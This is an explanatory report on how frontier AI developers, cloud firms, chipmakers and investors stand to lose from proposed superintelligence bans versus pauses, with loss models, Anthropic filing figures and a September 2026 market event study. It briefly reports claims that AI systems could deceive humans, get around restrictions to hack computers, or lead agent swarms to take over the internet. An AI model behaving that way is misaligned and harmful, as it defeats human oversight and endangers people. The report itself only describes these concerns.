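# Industry and investor opposition to permanent versus temporary limits on frontier AI

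## What is the difference between a permanent ban and a pause, and whose money is at stake?

Frontier artificial intelligence (AI) means the most capable current AI systems. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build them, and each new generation has generally taken more computing power than the last. Some of these companies openly say they are working toward superintelligence, which is AI that exceeds human ability across most or all cognitive tasks. In September 2026, lawmakers in the United States and Britain proposed laws that would permanently ban superintelligence. The American bill would also temporarily stop work on the most advanced existing kinds of system.

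Either a permanent ban or a pause would cost some companies and investors money, and they have many ways to resist. Losing a market forever is worse than losing it for a year or two, but actual bans and pauses differ in more than how long they last. This is the main reason it isn't obvious whether companies and investors would fight a ban much harder, or whether some firms would accept, or even want, a pause that also stopped all their competitors.

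### Bans, pauses and pacing

A permanent ban makes it illegal to build superintelligence, with no end date. A temporary pause, or halt, stops the most advanced AI development until a set date or until a stated condition is met. Pacing is milder, because developers keep building better models but deliberately slow down, for example by leaving time between models for outside tests.

Duration does not cleanly separate a ban from a pause. The best-known call for a pause, an open letter of 2023, asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. In 2025 the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio joined a call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that could end once scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported it. People tend to call the 2025 statement a ban, but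 it is structured as a pause with very demanding conditions for ending it. Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, quotes both appeals in the text of an earlier bill, *AI Data Center Moratorium*.

The data center bill that Sanders announced with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez in March 2026 would stop construction and upgrading of AI data centers until Congress passed a comprehensive AI law that expressly ended the moratorium, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. If Congress never passed such a law, the moratorium would never end. A permanent ban, on the other hand, could turn out to be temporary, since a later Congress can repeal it by an ordinary vote. Companies therefore have to guess how long either measure would last.

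The capability threshold is the line in a law that separates permitted AI systems from forbidden or paused ones. Legislators can define it by what a system can do, which addresses the concern directly but is hard to measure before the system exists, or by the number of arithmetic operations used in training, which is crude but easy to count. The pause in Sanders's superintelligence bill would start at 10²⁵ operations. Another Senate bill, S. 2938, sets the line for advanced systems ten times higher, at 10²⁶, according to the summary at Congress Docket. Outside estimates place GPT-4, now an old model, between the two, so a pause at 10²⁵ would stop a great deal of work already under way. A narrowly defined ban on superintelligence alone would not affect that work until a developer came near the ban's threshold. A temporary pause can therefore easily hurt developers more in its first year than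 a permanent ban.

A firm that halts alone loses customers and staff to its rivals, whereas a halt that binds every firm leaves their competitive positions roughly unchanged. That is presumably why the 2023 letter wanted a pause that was "public and verifiable" and included "all key actors". Companies have also promised to stop on their own in certain circumstances. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office for the September bill, quotes a Meta pledge to "stop development", an OpenAI pledge to "halt further development" and a 2023 Anthropic promise to "pause the scaling" of its models if the technology outran the safeguards. The bill's sponsors complain that none of the three has taken meaningful steps to keep its promise. A national law falls between a halt by one firm and a halt by all, because it binds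 every domestic competitor but no foreign ones.

### One bill with both measures in it

Sanders announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 with Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. They introduced it on 23 September. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

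The definition of superintelligence changed between those two dates. The summary released with the announcement, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system that could "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. According to Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026), the bill as introduced covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. It also covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

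A great deal of money could depend on whether a ban covers AI that matches human reasoning or only AI that exceeds it. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released its Astra model, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, as Axios noted. That term usually means AI that equals human reasoning. A prosecutor could therefore have made a case against Astra under the September summary, while OpenAI would have had a better defense under the later wording.

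That defense may be weak, because the bill also forbids any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a hostile column in a libertarian magazine, quotes the clause. The bill lists six such traits, and any one is enough to ban a system. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Others are the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

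Sanders and Casar have said that current models can automate AI research and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, which is also on the list. Reason argues that, by the sponsors' own account, the bill would outlaw systems the labs already have. Its reading looks right, though the magazine has an obvious point of view. Casar, too, presented the clause as a ban when he introduced the bill. If a court agreed, the permanent part of the act would restrict the labs as soon as the temporary part did, and would continue to do so after the pause ended.

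The prohibition covers anyone who develops, possesses, funds or deploys such a system, even for internal company use. Venture investors and banks would notice the word "funds", because it subjects them to the ban directly, in addition to any fall in the value of what they own. "Possesses" might worry a cloud company that stores other firms' models, though courts would have to decide how broadly the word applies.

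The pause would begin at once for systems above the 10²⁵ threshold. It would have no fixed end date and would last until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After passing the act, Congress could prolong the pause without voting to do so, by giving the department too little money to hire people. Developers that accepted the pause would also be accepting a licensing regime after it. Any company that builds or sells advanced AI would then need a charter from the department, Stan reported. Firms would also have to submit plans before development and win final approval before releasing a system to the public.

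According to the sponsors' summary, breaking the pause would carry the same maximum penalties as breaking the ban. People could go to prison for up to 20 years, a term that Sanders and Casar liken to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face forced dissolution, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Both reckless and intentional violations would be crimes. The severity of the penalties therefore gives a firm no reason to oppose one measure more than the other.

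To address foreign competitors, the bill would only instruct the US government to seek international agreements, coordinate with allies and pursue measures such as export controls. Casar said some people, including some in the tech industry, had objected to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement, Roll Call reported.

The bill faced "long odds" in the Republican-controlled Congress, according to Cappelletti (2026) in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, an Associated Press report written before the November midterm elections. In the same week, President Donald Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and described the technology as a race that the United States was winning against China. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously,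 wanted something "more measured" and did not endorse the ban. Cappelletti also reported support from individuals in the industry, including a researcher on OpenAI's safety staff and a Google DeepMind engineer, who stressed that he was not speaking for his employer.

The bill lapses when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. For the next Congress, Casar has described a "skinny bill" that would deal only with recursive self-improvement (RSI), meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He thinks it might attract Republicans. His slogan is "Ban RSI", but in the interview that Reason cites, he described a limit that would last until people had better control of the situation, which makes it a pause.

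The act illustrates the difference between a permanent ban and a pause well, but lobbying against it does not by itself show which one a company opposes. The company may instead be objecting to the precursor list or the charters.

Britain has a simpler proposal, the Artificial Superintelligence Bill, which Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced on 8 September 2026. It would prohibit "the development, deployment and operation" of such systems, and its headline terms include no pause on less capable ones. Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short case for a new law but rarely leads to one. Stan reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026) that more than 70 members of both houses, including 15 former ministers, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham in support of the bill. They asked him to back it and to use Britain's G20 presidency to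 seek an international agreement. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Parliament had scheduled the bill's second reading, the first full debate, for 13 November.

### Whose money is at stake

A firm's stake is what it would lose if a measure took effect, and the firms involved earn their money in quite different ways.

Frontier developers train the models. They sell subscriptions to chatbots and other assistants, and they charge businesses to build the models into their own products, usually by the amount of text processed. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on that income. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI division belong to companies that make most of their money from advertising, and those companies could lose the superintelligence business entirely and still have a very large business left. All of these developers spend heavily on models that have not yet earned anything,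 hoping the next one will be worth more than the last.

Much of that spending goes to hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google that build data centers and rent them out. AI developers are among their biggest customers, but banks, retailers and governments rent from them too. Microsoft also holds shares in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google hold shares in Anthropic. A limit on frontier AI could reduce both the hyperscalers' rental income and the value of those shares. Google also develops AI and designs AI chips, so it is hard to say what its overall interest in a pause would be.

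Neoclouds, of which CoreWeave is the best known, are younger companies that mainly rent out AI chips. They often borrow money to buy the chips and pledge them as collateral. They have fewer other customers to fall back on, and they owe interest even if nobody is renting the chips.

Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers use for frontier AI, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. Chipmakers earn money when they sell chips, with no rent afterwards, so their income depends on customers' spending on new chips and data centers. A freeze on construction, as in Sanders's data center bill, would quickly reduce chipmakers' income even if every existing model kept running. A ban on superintelligence alone would reduce it only if the ban persuaded customers that they needed fewer chips.

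Venture investors and lenders help finance these companies. Venture investors buy shares in young firms and profit only if they can later sell them for more, through a stock market listing or a takeover. They can lose nearly everything on most of their investments and still do well from one enormous success. Lenders, including banks, bondholders and private credit funds, earn a fixed rate of interest however well the borrower does, so a borrower's enormous success is worth little to them beyond the assurance of repayment. A venture fund that paid for a chance at superintelligence therefore has a stake in its development that a bank lending against a data center running today's chatbots does not.

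Ordinary savers own shares in the listed companies, often without having chosen to, because pension and index funds buy the whole market. Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet, make up a large part of it. Together these savers have a good deal of money at risk, but they are scattered and few would call a legislator about it.

### How companies exert influence

Companies and large investors lobby legislators directly, through their own staff or hired lobbyists. In the United States, firms must disclose what they spend on this. Trade groups lobby for many firms together, so a company can support a rule under its own name while an association it pays argues against it. Firms also fund think tanks, which give officials studies and proposed wording as expert advice. In elections, firms and their executives can give to super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend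 unlimited sums but may not give to candidates. Once a law has passed, a company can sue to block it or narrow its definitions, and a phrase like "could lead to" would make such a lawsuit more likely. A company can also threaten to move its work abroad. This threat is easy to make, and it is more persuasive against a law in one country than against a halt that binds every country where the firm might go.

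## How much would a ban cost a company, and how much would a pause?

A permanent ban eliminates all the profit a company expected from the forbidden systems, while a pause delays it. A pause often costs the company much less, but depending on which systems each law covers, a two-year pause could cost anywhere from a fifth as much as a ban to slightly more than a ban. The numbers in the model below are illustrative, since nobody knows how large the profits from superintelligence would be, or whether there would be any.

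### A simple model of the loss

Present value is what future profits are worth today. A dollar that arrives later is worth less now because an investor could have earned a return on it by then, and because it may never arrive. The discount rate expresses this as a percentage per year. At 12%, a plausible rate for a risky company, a dollar of profit delayed by one year is worth about 89 cents, and a dollar delayed by two years is worth about 79 cents.

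Let S be the present value of all the profits a company expects from systems above the ban's threshold. A ban costs the company S. Now suppose that a pause pushes the whole stream of profits back by T years and changes nothing else. At a discount rate of r, the delayed stream is worth S × e^(−rT), where e is the mathematical constant of about 2.718. The pause therefore costs the difference:

S(1 − e^(−rT))

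If S is set at 100, each result is a percentage of what the ban would cost. With r at 12%, a two-year pause costs about 21, a five-year pause 45, a ten-year pause 70 and a twenty-year pause 91. The early years account for most of the loss because profits from the distant future are worth little today, so a twenty-year pause costs shareholders almost as much as a ban.

Investors who want higher annual returns would lose a larger share of S in a pause. If the pause lasted two years, a venture fund that wants 25% a year would lose 39% of S, while a pension fund that accepts 6% would lose 11%.

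These figures treat the end of the pause as certain. If q is the chance that it never ends, the expected loss is S(1 − (1 − q)e^(−rT)). With q at 30%, a pause that is supposed to last two years costs about 45, as much as a five-year pause that is sure to end. The risk that the pause never ends would be hard to dismiss under Sanders's bill, where it lasts until a new department has its staff and rules. In this example, a company negotiating over a pause would gain about as much from guaranteeing that the two-year pause ends on time as from cutting the five-year pause to two.

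The same formula works for a ban that Congress might repeal. If investors see an even chance of repeal after ten years, the ban costs 85 instead of 100.

A pause usually also covers systems that a narrow ban would allow. Let G be the present value of profits from new advanced systems above the pause's threshold but below the ban's. The pause delays these profits as well as those counted in S, so it costs (S + G)(1 − e^(−rT)). If G is 400, a two-year pause costs about 107. A narrow ban still costs 100, and a ban broad enough to cover the additional systems costs 500.

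| Measure | Delays or removes S only | S only, with a 30% chance that the pause never ends | Affects S and G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year pause | 21 | 45 | 107 |
| Five-year pause | 45 | 62 | 226 |
| Ten-year pause | 70 | 79 | 349 |
| Twenty-year pause | 91 | 94 | 455 |
| Permanent ban | 100 | 100 | 500 |

The threshold can affect the cost more than the duration does. Lengthening the broad pause from two years to twenty adds about 350 to its cost, whereas lowering the ban's threshold to cover G adds 400. With these numbers, a company would prefer the narrow ban to any broad pause longer than about 22 months.

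The result depends heavily on G. A two-year pause costs more than the narrow ban only if G is at least 3.7 times S. If G were 200, the pause would cost 64 and the ban would again cost more. A developer should therefore worry more about the ban if it expects most of its profit from superintelligence, and more about the pause if it expects to make its money from better coding assistants.

How hard a company fights a measure should also depend on how likely it is to pass. A ban that would cost the company 100 and has a 5% chance of becoming law has an expected cost of 5. A broad two-year pause with a 20% chance has an expected cost of 21.

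### Training costs, idle chips and departing staff

The formula fits a company that could close for two years at no expense and reopen unchanged. Real developers would still have bills during a pause, though they would also save some money.

The main saving is on training. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent about $9.7 billion on computing for research and development in the first half of 2026, according to Garfinkle's *Anthropic's S-1 embodies all the contradictions of the AI boom* (2026). That figure is probably too high, because EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026) puts all computing and infrastructure expenses at $8.945 billion for the same six months. The $9.7 billion may be the whole research budget, including salaries. Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) reports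 that serving customers cost Anthropic $2.4 billion. If nearly all of that went on computing, about $6.5 billion of the $8.945 billion was left for research and internal use.

The company's operating loss in that half-year was $693 million, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), a Chinese report on the share prospectus. Cutting spending on research computing by a ninth would have turned the loss into a profit. A developer that stopped training but kept selling its existing models might therefore report better results in the first year of a pause than before, provided it could stop paying for the computers or find another use for them.

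At first, Anthropic could probably find another use for its training chips. Demand for Claude has been so strong that the company has had to buy extra computing on short-term contracts, at prices well above those in its long-term deals. During a halt in training, it could use its long-term capacity to serve customers and let the short-term contracts lapse. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* thought that a shortage of computing could hold back sales at current growth rates, which is a reason to doubt that many chips would sit idle in the early months.

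Chips might sit idle later, especially if data centers planned years earlier kept opening. Idle chips lose value quickly. If a chip has a useful life of five years, two idle years use up 40% of it, and the owner then has to rent it out in competition with newer, more efficient chips.

During a pause, a company would find it harder to keep its staff than its chips. Ortutay (2026) noted in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that Anthropic named the loss of key employees among the risks to its business. If only one country paused, its researchers could take jobs abroad. A worldwide pause would remove that option, but researchers could still move to other fields, or retire if they owned valuable shares. A developer that lost its best researchers would come out of a two-year pause more than two years behind its old schedule.

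### Contracts that continue through a pause

Anthropic has disclosed enough about its contracts for outsiders to estimate how long it could last. In October 2026 it filed the prospectus (Form S-1) required before its first sale of shares to the public, and on 2 November it added third-quarter results. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported quarterly revenue of $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and an operating loss of $567 million. The net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of it was a non-cash accounting charge for the increased value of notes convertible into Anthropic's shares.

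Anthropic disclosed about $895.4 billion in future spending commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. About $69.8 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026, and about $447.5 billion in total is due through 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Almost all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045. Anthropic expects to pay a further $150 billion to $175 billion under contracts that name no fixed sum.

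Some of this money would never come due. About $213.8 billion is in arrangements with termination rights or unmet conditions. But some of the long-term contracts are "take-or-pay", meaning Anthropic can owe the money even if it doesn't use the computers. Courts sometimes excuse a party from a contract when a new law makes it illegal to carry out. A developer could not count on that here, because renting chips would stay legal even if training a large model on them became illegal.

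Anthropic's customers are much freer to leave. Many can cut their usage or cancel with little or no notice, Kahn reported. At the end of June, Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion in contracted revenue that it had not yet earned. The company has been offering discounts to businesses that sign multi-year deals with a fixed minimum spend, and those deals would also give it some protection in a pause.

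By a rough calculation, Anthropic would probably survive a two-year pause that left its existing models on sale. Suppose the pause froze its revenue at the third-quarter level, or $68 billion a year. That would almost cover the computing commitments due in the first 12 months, though not wages or other costs. From October 2027 to the end of 2030, the commitments average about $116 billion a year, so the shortfall on computing alone would be $48 billion a year. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, enough to cover that gap for about three years.

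A law that also took those models off the market, as the precursor clause in Sanders's bill might, would be far more dangerous to the company. With no revenue, the same $146.6 billion would cover its computing commitments for about 20 months, and for less time once it paid staff and other suppliers. Part of the total is a credit line, and lenders often set conditions that a company without revenue would struggle to meet. Anthropic's share sale in November raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). That could extend the time by up to eight months, though some of the money may have gone to existing shareholders who sold in the offering.

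Anthropic could use its termination rights to last longer, and its suppliers might rather renegotiate than have a customer go bankrupt. But Anthropic signed these contracts assuming that its revenue would keep growing, and it told investors in its prospectus that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its obligations under them. A pause could therefore hurt the company by stopping its sales from growing, even if they didn't fall.

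Anthropic's spending commitments are future income for its suppliers. It has agreed to buy computing worth about $114.5 billion from Google, $110 billion from Amazon and $44.9 billion from Microsoft, according to Huxiu. Garfinkle reported another contract, worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, with SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company. Take-or-pay terms protect these suppliers from a pause for as long as Anthropic can pay. If it ran out of money, they would bear the loss. Anthropic also buys from Nscale and Lambda, two neoclouds that would have more trouble absorbing the loss of a large customer.

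OpenAI's contracts are harder to examine because it has yet to publish a prospectus. Investors valued the company at $852 billion in late March, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Files to Go Public* (2026). Parekh (2026) wrote in *AI*, a newsletter article on Anthropic's filing, that OpenAI is now likely to list next year. Anthropic's estimated endurance is a poor guide to OpenAI's, since two companies with similar commitments could hold very different amounts of cash.

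### Why debt makes a short pause dangerous

Neoclouds also have loans to repay. For example, a hypothetical company might borrow $8 billion to buy $10 billion worth of chips. At 10% interest, with the principal repaid in equal parts over five years, it would owe $2.4 billion in the first year. If it rented out the chips for $3.5 billion a year and spent $0.7 billion on power, buildings and staff, it would have $2.8 billion left, which is $0.4 billion more than it would owe its lenders that year.

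Suppose a pause then leaves a third of the chips without a customer. Rental income falls to about $2.3 billion, which leaves the company $1.6 billion after running costs, but it owes payments of $2.4 billion. If it started with $0.5 billion in cash, it would run out of money in about eight months. New lenders would be wary because the chips that secure the loan would also be losing value.

A two-year pause would wipe out this company's shareholders, although the formula would put the cost at only about a fifth of its future profits. Whoever bought the chips from the lenders would collect the profits once the pause ended. For the original shareholders, the pause would be as bad as a permanent ban. It could easily be worse than a narrow ban on superintelligence, under which all the chips might still be rented out to run chatbots.

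An industry of such companies would be even more fragile, because each one's customers and lenders would also be in trouble. In November 2026 the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described the financing of AI as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank thought this made stress in one part of the financial system more likely to spread. It expected hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice the previous year's total and about 8% of all bonds from financially solid companies, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). With chipmakers and data center operators included, the industry was borrowing more than the British government.

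The Bank put the hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion. Off-balance-sheet commitments are promises that do not appear as debt in a company's main accounts. Often a separate company borrows the money to build a data center, and the hyperscaler promises to lease the building or guarantees the loan. This keeps the loan out of the hyperscaler's own debts, but makes it hard to tell who would bear the loss if the data center stood empty.

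The Bank warned that these commitments could come under strain if people lowered their expectations of future AI revenue. A pause would be one reason to lower them, and a narrow ban would be a weaker one unless lenders had been counting on superintelligence to create demand for the data centers. The hyperscalers have large profits from other businesses and could keep paying interest through a pause of a year or two. The danger is greater for smaller borrowers who need new loans during the pause to repay old ones.

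Debt therefore gives lenders and neoclouds a strong reason to oppose even a short pause, whatever they think about superintelligence. Legislators could reduce this opposition, for instance by exempting the use of existing models or by announcing a pause well before it starts.

### Do current valuations depend on superintelligence?

If investors attach no value to superintelligence, S is zero and a narrow ban would cost them nothing. Anthropic is a good test case because almost all of its value comes from frontier AI. It began trading in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Combs, 2026, *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX*). That is about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue.

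Current profits account for very little of that valuation. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which leaves out stock-based pay and some charitable charges, was 15% in the third quarter. At that margin it earns about $10 billion a year before tax. If those earnings never grew, they would be worth about $85 billion at a 12% discount rate, which is 6% of the valuation, so the other 94% depends on growth.

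To justify a $1.5 trillion valuation, Anthropic might have to make about $220 billion a year in profit within five years and then increase that profit by 4% a year indefinitely. This estimate ignores its cash and any profit it makes before then. If it kept 30% of its revenue as profit, it would need more than $700 billion in annual revenue, roughly 11 times the present rate. That is an enormous amount to make from selling software to businesses, but Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew twelvefold in the past year. The company expects growth to slow, and growth has already dropped from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third.

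Anthropic's account of its plans is one reason to think that investors are paying for more than ordinary software. After going through the prospectus in detail, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve this. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* presents closing the loop as a possible future stage in which AI agents could build and train models. The company says in its prospectus that its models already write "a large and growing share" of its code and do more and more of its research.

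Self-improving AI could lead to superintelligence, but investors might value it only because it could produce better coding tools at lower cost. Sanders's bill would ban systems able to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, whatever investors' reasons for valuing them. If Mowshowitz has read the prospectus correctly, the ban would block the central part of Anthropic's plan.

The risk disclosures do not show that anyone has included profits from superintelligence in the share price. Anthropic warned investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that insurers might be unable to cover the damage from an AI catastrophe (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The company evidently thinks that very powerful systems are possible, but lawyers include risks in a prospectus partly so that shareholders cannot later sue over undisclosed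 risks.

Anthropic warned that its models might advance faster than its safety measures, and that this could lead to "regulatory intervention" and harm the business, Ortutay reported. Investors who took this seriously would already have lowered the price they were willing to pay, so a pause they had partly expected would cost them less than the formula suggests.

Analysts have mostly valued Anthropic as an ordinary, fast-growing supplier to businesses. In June 2026 the research firm PitchBook (2026) scored it 8.2 out of 10. The score gave revenue quality a weight of 25%; capital efficiency, governance and the durability of its competitive advantage 20% each; and independence in computing 15%. It had no separate item for superintelligence. PitchBook was most impressed by the revenue, 80% of which came from businesses, and estimated that existing customers were increasing their spending by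 at least 40% a year.

That estimate turned out to be far too low. According to Huxiu, the prospectus put net revenue retention at about 900%, meaning that existing customers were spending nine times as much as a year earlier. Even if they increased their spending by only 40% a year, as PitchBook's figure implies, they alone would take revenue past $700 billion in about seven years. Growth is unlikely to stay that high for seven years, but the calculation makes the valuation look less dependent on an extraordinary new technology.

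The history of the valuation also supports the ordinary view. In May 2026 Anthropic announced revenue at an annual rate of $47 billion, and soon afterwards private investors valued it at $965 billion, about 21 times as much. By November the valuation had risen by more than half, but the multiple of revenue was still only about 22. If investors had come to expect superintelligence to be much nearer or more profitable, the valuation should have risen faster than revenue. This compares only two valuations, one from a private market and one from a public market, and a constant multiple could also include a constant allowance for superintelligence.

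Investors who think superintelligence is unlikely can still pay a lot for a share in it, and they could easily allow for that chance without putting it in a spreadsheet. Suppose they see a 10% chance that Anthropic will build superintelligence and earn profits with a present value of $5 trillion. That chance is worth $500 billion, a third of the company's valuation.

A two-year pause that delayed all of Anthropic's future profits would cost about 21% of its valuation, or $320 billion. A narrow ban would cost whatever share of the valuation comes from superintelligence, so it would cost more than the pause if that share exceeds 21%. Ordinary products probably justify most of the valuation, but if they account for three-quarters of it and superintelligence for the rest, the ban would still cost more. The pause might also leave a third of the valuation untouched, because current models would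 keep earning money. The ban would then cost more if superintelligence made up over 14% of the valuation.

The share is surely smaller for hyperscalers and lenders. A chipmaker's share is harder to guess, since customers may be buying chips now in the hope of building it.

The people who would bear these losses do not always decide how a company responds to them. At Anthropic, a special share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can generally choose a majority of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' profits against the interests of others the company affects. Its shareholders might therefore be unable to make the company oppose a pause, even if they could lose hundreds of billions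 of dollars from it.

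## How did investors react when a slowdown began to look possible?

On Saturday 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of the most capable AI models. OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk agreed with him. When markets opened on Monday, investors sold chipmakers' shares heavily but bought shares in Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, three of the chipmakers' biggest customers. The announcement of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act eleven days earlier had caused no visible fall in Nvidia's value, although the act would go much further than anything Amodei proposed.

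Share prices are a useful check on what companies say in public, because investors who misjudge a threat lose money. Prices give some idea of who expects to lose from a law, but they do not show how hard a company would fight it.

### How a share price can reveal an expected loss

Economists use event studies to estimate how news affects a company's value. A share price already reflects what investors know, so its change after a surprise is an estimate of the surprise's effect. The researcher first estimates how the share price would have moved without the news, usually from its past relationship with the whole market. For example, if a share normally moves twice as much as the market and the market falls by 0.5%, the share should fall by 1%. If it falls by 3.4%, the researcher attributes the remaining 2.4 percentage points to the news.

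Let V be what a company would be worth if a limit on AI were impossible, L the loss if the limit took effect, and p the chance that investors give it. The company's market value is then V − pL. If news raises the chance from p to p′, the value changes by

−(p′ − p)L

Suppose a company would be worth 100 without the limit, and the limit would cost it 40. News that raises the chance of the limit from 5% to 10% lowers the company's value from 98 to 96. If the limit would cost only 20, its chance would have to rise by ten percentage points to produce the same fall. We therefore can't tell from the price alone whether investors expect a likely, moderate loss or an unlikely, severe one. Investors may also ignore a ruinous law if they are sure it will never pass.

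### The market on 14 September

The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks large chip companies, closed down 5.9%. That was its biggest one-day fall since 1 July, according to Luo (2026), in *特朗普抨击Anthropic CEO*, a Chinese summary of the day's business news. The roughly 50 trading days in between included most of a month in which the index lost 21%, its worst month since October 2008, as Vlastelica (2026) reported in *Wall Street’s favorite bet comes undone as chips whipsaw market*. A one-day fall of 5.9% was therefore unusual even for such volatile shares, and it is unlikely to have come on that Monday by chance.

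Most of the figures in the table are closing prices. They come from Luo, from Choe's Associated Press report *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (2026), and from inews24's Korean report *뉴욕증시, 반도체주 급락* (2026). The figures for the four large cloud and advertising companies are from late that morning and come from Roytburg's *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (2026).

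| Company or index | Business | Change on 14 September |
|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | Chips | −5.9% |
| Nvidia | AI chips | −3.4% |
| AMD, Broadcom, Intel | Chips | −4.4%, −4.8%, −5.6% |
| Marvell | Chips for data centers | −7.3% |
| Lumentum, Coherent, Corning | Optical parts and fiber | about −10% to −13% |
| SoftBank | Large investor in OpenAI | −10.7% |
| Amazon | Cloud and retail | −1.6% (morning) |
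| Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet | Cloud, software, advertising | +1.4%, +1.6%, almost +2% (morning) |
| Adobe, Intuit, Autodesk | Software | +5.3%, +5.5%, +7.8% |
| Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike | Cybersecurity | +13.1%, +13.9% |
| S&P 500 | Large US companies | −0.5% |

Alphabet and Meta probably kept their gains. They are the largest members of the communication services sector, which closed up 2.8%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026). Microsoft is harder to judge because it belongs to the technology sector, which fell 1.7%, partly due to losses at Nvidia and the other chipmakers.

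Other bad news was worrying investors that day. An attack had closed an important Saudi pipeline, oil was above $105 a barrel, and the yield on ten-year US government bonds touched 5% for the first time in nearly three years. Investors also expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates that Wednesday. Higher rates hurt companies whose profits lie far in the future, including much of the AI industry.

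In an event study, though, only changes matter. Oil rose by just 1% on the day, and the ten-year yield rose from 4.96% on Friday to 4.98%. Traders already put the chance of a rate rise at around 90%. Rates and oil also cannot easily explain why software companies rose by 5% or more while chipmakers fell, since higher rates usually hurt both. Competition from AI had been threatening those software companies, so slower AI was good news for them. The differences between companies are therefore better evidence of a reaction to the slowdown than the overall market's fall is.

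Cybersecurity shares may have risen because investors expected more cyberattacks, whether or not AI development slowed down. Amodei had also warned that within six to 12 months AI could become capable of leading a swarm of agents that took over the internet.

The one-day figures may also understate the reaction. The argument over AI safety had been growing since the previous week, when the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned, according to ifeng's *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发* (2026). Nvidia's value fell by 8.3% over the five sessions ending on 14 September, according to Yicai's *“AI减速论”砸向芯片股* (2026), so it had already dropped about 5% before Amodei's essay could affect the price. Worries about inflation and the cost of AI, rather than fear of a slowdown, could account for much of that earlier drop.

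On Monday alone, Nvidia fell about 2.4% more than the market's move would predict, assuming it normally moves twice as much as the market. If the possible slowdown explains that whole difference, and investors thought a slowdown would reduce Nvidia's value by a fifth, they had raised their estimate of the chance of a slowdown by 12 percentage points. If they thought it would halve Nvidia's value, they had raised their estimate by about five points. Investors were reacting to pacing, and none of the three executives had asked for a permanent ban, so the day's prices cannot show how much worse a ban would be.

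### Would the cloud companies stop building?

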